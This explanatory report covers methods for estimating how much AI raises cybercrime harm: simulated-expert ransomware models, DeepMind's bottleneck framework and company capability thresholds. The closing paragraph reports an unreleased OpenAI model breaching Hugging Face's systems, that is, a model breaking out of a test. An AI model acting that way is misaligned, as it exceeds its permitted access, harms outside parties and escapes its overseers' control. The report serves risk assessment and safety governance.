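1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
3. Multiply the values to get one possible figure for yearly harm.
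4. Repeat, in this case 100,000 times, and see how the results are spread.

The table gives the simulated experts' results for the small-firm scenario. "Late 2025" means AI that scored about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. "Saturation" means AI that can reliably do every task in both. Where the table gives a single figure, it is the most likely value.

| | Late 2025 | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
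| Groups | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 61% | 60% |
| Yearly harm | $103 million | $196 million |
| Yearly harm, 5th to 95th percentile | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure with AI can't be compared with the $102 million figure without it, because the first is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of most likely values. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way as the second figure gives about $260 million for the AI of late 2025 and $590 million at saturation, or roughly 2.5 and 6 times the figure without AI. These multiples are a rough calculation from the published values, not the team's own estimates of uplift.

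The top of the range for late 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. Some of that uncertainty matters less in comparisons. If there are really 20 gangs instead of 10, the harm doubles both with and without AI, so the ratio stays the same. Murray and colleagues therefore suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The AI of late 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The estimates were significantly higher still at saturation. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario.

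The estimated harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware at large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Part of the fall, however, came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as losses, the method calculates the average from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

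average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the most likely loss is $10 million and the range without AI runs from $2 million to $78 million, for an average of $20 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI changes nothing might keep the $10 million but give a narrower range of $5 million to $15 million. The average drops to $10 million, so AI appears to halve the loss. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way.

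### Human and simulated experts

The simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of losses, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts predicted a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

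Agreement on the steps is therefore weak support for using simulated experts in the other eight scenarios. If the simulated experts were too cautious there as well, the published increases are too small. But the human experts may also have been wrong. One apparently overlooked the no-AI estimate and gave a value only a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

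A careful expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The team measured how closely each person's ranges followed this pattern, using a correlation in which 1 would be perfect. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some people's stated confidence was much more informative than others'.

The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI. For example, their estimate of the chance of running malicious code fell slightly. This should not happen, because the more capable AI can do everything the less capable one can. The human experts' estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, but these experts had seen all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give answers in ascending order.

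Murray and colleagues report a separate test in which the team altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test shows that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but the nine figures he accepted could still be wrong.

### Where the estimates are weakest

Some links between the benchmarks and real attacks are weak. The team tied the chance that a victim pays to Cybench, because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files. Whether a firm pays depends more on its backups, insurance and policy, and many of the experts struggled to infer anything about negotiation from a hacking puzzle. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (the manipulation of people), although amateur phishing had the largest estimated increase for the AI of late 2025.

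The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for new models. Claude Mythos Preview had nearly saturated Cybench by April 2026, only months after the team ran its simulations. For the factors tied to Cybench, the "saturation" column by then described an existing model. The method can't distinguish that model from a stronger one, such as GPT-6 Astra, on those factors because Cybench has no harder task to ask about.

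Although each step in an attack is conditional on the one before, the main factors are mostly treated as separate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how the number of attackers rises with the chance of success, though more people will presumably try an attack that works more often. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with 10 gangs and a 5% success rate, or strong, with 30 gangs and a 15% success rate. Multiplying gangs by success rate in each case and then averaging the results gives 2.5. Multiplying the average number of gangs by the average success rate gives only 2, so ignoring the link underestimates the harm by a fifth. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves some of this link, because an expert who expects AI to help a lot will tend to give high values throughout.

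Criminals also change their methods. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to steal and encrypt data but increasingly just steals it. A group that makes this change drops out of the small-firm scenario, so harm in that scenario would fall even if the group's victims lost as much as before.

The team left out defenders' use of AI altogether because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster, but says later versions could include it. Since then, AI has helped defenders find thousands of flaws, though many remain unpatched. If half the firms in the scenario patched in time, the gangs would have fewer targets, but the effect on the estimate would depend on whether the gangs attacked other firms instead.

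The model also assumes that every attacker has full use of the AI, without safeguards. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets that access. If that chance were 40%, the extra harm from AI would be 60% smaller, assuming that attackers without access caused as much harm as before.

The experts gave ranges for average losses, which poorly capture a rare attack that costs a thousand times as much as the usual one. The team recommends modelling such attacks separately. It also warns that its nine scenarios are too narrow to add up to a total for all cybercrime.

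Researchers could eventually test the predictions against incident data. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI scores near the maximum on BountyBench, each gang will steal and encrypt data in enough additional attacks for security companies to notice the rise. But AI models and attack numbers both change constantly, so a rise would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI capability. The team would prefer to publish predictions before user trials and compare them with the results.

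### Where help with building tools enters

Writing malware with AI falls under the ATT&CK tactic "Resource Development". In the small-firm scenario, Murray and colleagues set the chance of success at this step to 100%, because a gang without tools can't start an attack. AI can't raise this probability any further, so its help with malware has to be counted in other factors.

The team expects better tools to improve later steps. For example, malware that antivirus software misses would raise the chance of running malicious code. If that chance rose from 50% to 60% and nothing else changed, yearly harm would rise from $102 million to about $123 million. The team counts a gang that fails to prepare its tools as making fewer attempts. Some of the human experts also thought AI could bring in new gangs using old, publicly available ransomware code, which would raise the number of attackers. Others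 replied that new gangs would struggle without a reputation, because victims have to believe the threat.

The method can therefore include help with building tools, but it doesn't estimate that help separately. An expert who raises their estimate of the chance of running malicious code may be thinking of better malware, advice during the attack, or both.

Tools that one person builds and many rent are harder to model. The scenario counts the gangs that rent ransomware but treats the operator who supplies it as background. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that criminals who do only part of an attack are a challenge for their models, and suggest linking several models.

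Unrecorded AI help could also affect the no-AI baseline, which comes mostly from the two or three years before the study. The team assumes that any AI help attackers had in those years made a negligible difference, and notes that a leading model could solve only 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. The assumption is therefore reasonable for complicated attacks, but a weak model may still have saved a programmer some time.

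### DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

In Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the search for bottlenecks starts from the resources an attack requires. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, which has kept many people from attempting attacks that depend on one. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could drastically reduce the resources attackers need.

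Their method has four stages:

1. Assemble a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks and chose seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown flaws.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack, using investigators' records and experts' estimates of cost. According to Murray and colleagues, a step counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.
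3. Test how well an AI performs the work at those bottlenecks.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the AI could reduce the cost of attacks.

AI can save an attacker more by halving the cost of an expensive step than by eliminating the cost of a cheap one. If finding a flaw accounts for 60% of an attack's cost, halving the cost of that step makes the whole attack 30% cheaper. If writing the ransom note accounts for 2%, having AI write it for free saves only 2%.

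Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, allowing at most 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 40% of attempts on operational security (which includes avoiding detection), 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale.

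By September 2026 the pattern had reversed, and GPT-6 Astra was far better at exploiting flaws than at evasion in Irregular's tests. The two sets of challenges may differ in difficulty, so the results can't be compared directly. Still, a defender who had set priorities by the early results might have worried too little about exploits.

DeepMind's framework is meant to help defenders decide where to spend money, and it doesn't predict how many attacks will happen or what they will cost. If an attack becomes half as expensive, criminals might attack twice as often, take on harder targets or keep the savings, and a risk model has to estimate which they will do. Murray and colleagues chose probabilities over costs because probabilities are easier to combine and apply to more kinds of risk. They regard the two approaches as complementary, though, and accept that costs may give a simpler idea of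 uplift.

### Company thresholds

According to Murray and colleagues (2025), the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share a basic design. Each company sets levels of dangerous capability, attaches safeguards to each level and tests its models to see which levels they have reached. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also begun to use "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. An estimate of harm could serve as evidence in such an argument.

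The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence and a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

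The table compares several kinds of criterion. The first two are the alternative ways for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level.

| Criterion | What a test can show | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems | Whether an exploit worked without human help | How many is "many", and which systems count |
| New kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Whether the model reached the goal | Whether the attack was new |
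| "Material uplift" | The difference between people with and without AI | Which people and tasks matter, and how large a difference is material |
| Lower cost at bottlenecks | Time taken and success rate | How much cheaper the whole attack becomes |
| A limit on expected yearly harm | Only some of the inputs | Most of the factors, and how much harm is acceptable |

OpenAI's Critical criteria are the closest to a direct test, because an observer can see whether a browser's defences have failed. But a model that meets one of these criteria in OpenAI's laboratory may not meet it elsewhere, as the different results for GPT-6 Astra showed. "Material uplift" is much vaguer. In the ransomware example, better malware added $21 million a year, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is material.

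A limit on harm would make such disagreements explicit. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator could similarly cap the chance that an AI model adds more than $1 billion a year to cyber losses. But if the estimates ranged as widely as those for small-firm ransomware, a company and its critics could easily disagree about whether a model was under the limit.

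OpenAI has combined test scores with judgement in its decisions. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach the "High" risk level, though it did not declare that a score of 76% met it.

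OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. "Cannot rule out" is a lower bar than proof. It is also a safer rule when tests are poor, because weak evidence leads to more caution, whereas a company that requires proof can avoid a high rating by testing badly.

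Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Besides the finding about Astra, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the nine risk models covers an event like this, because each starts with a number of human attackers. When a model breaks out of a test, that number could be zero, so the formula would give an expected harm of zero. An estimate would have to start from something else, such as how many tests a company runs and how often a model breaks out.
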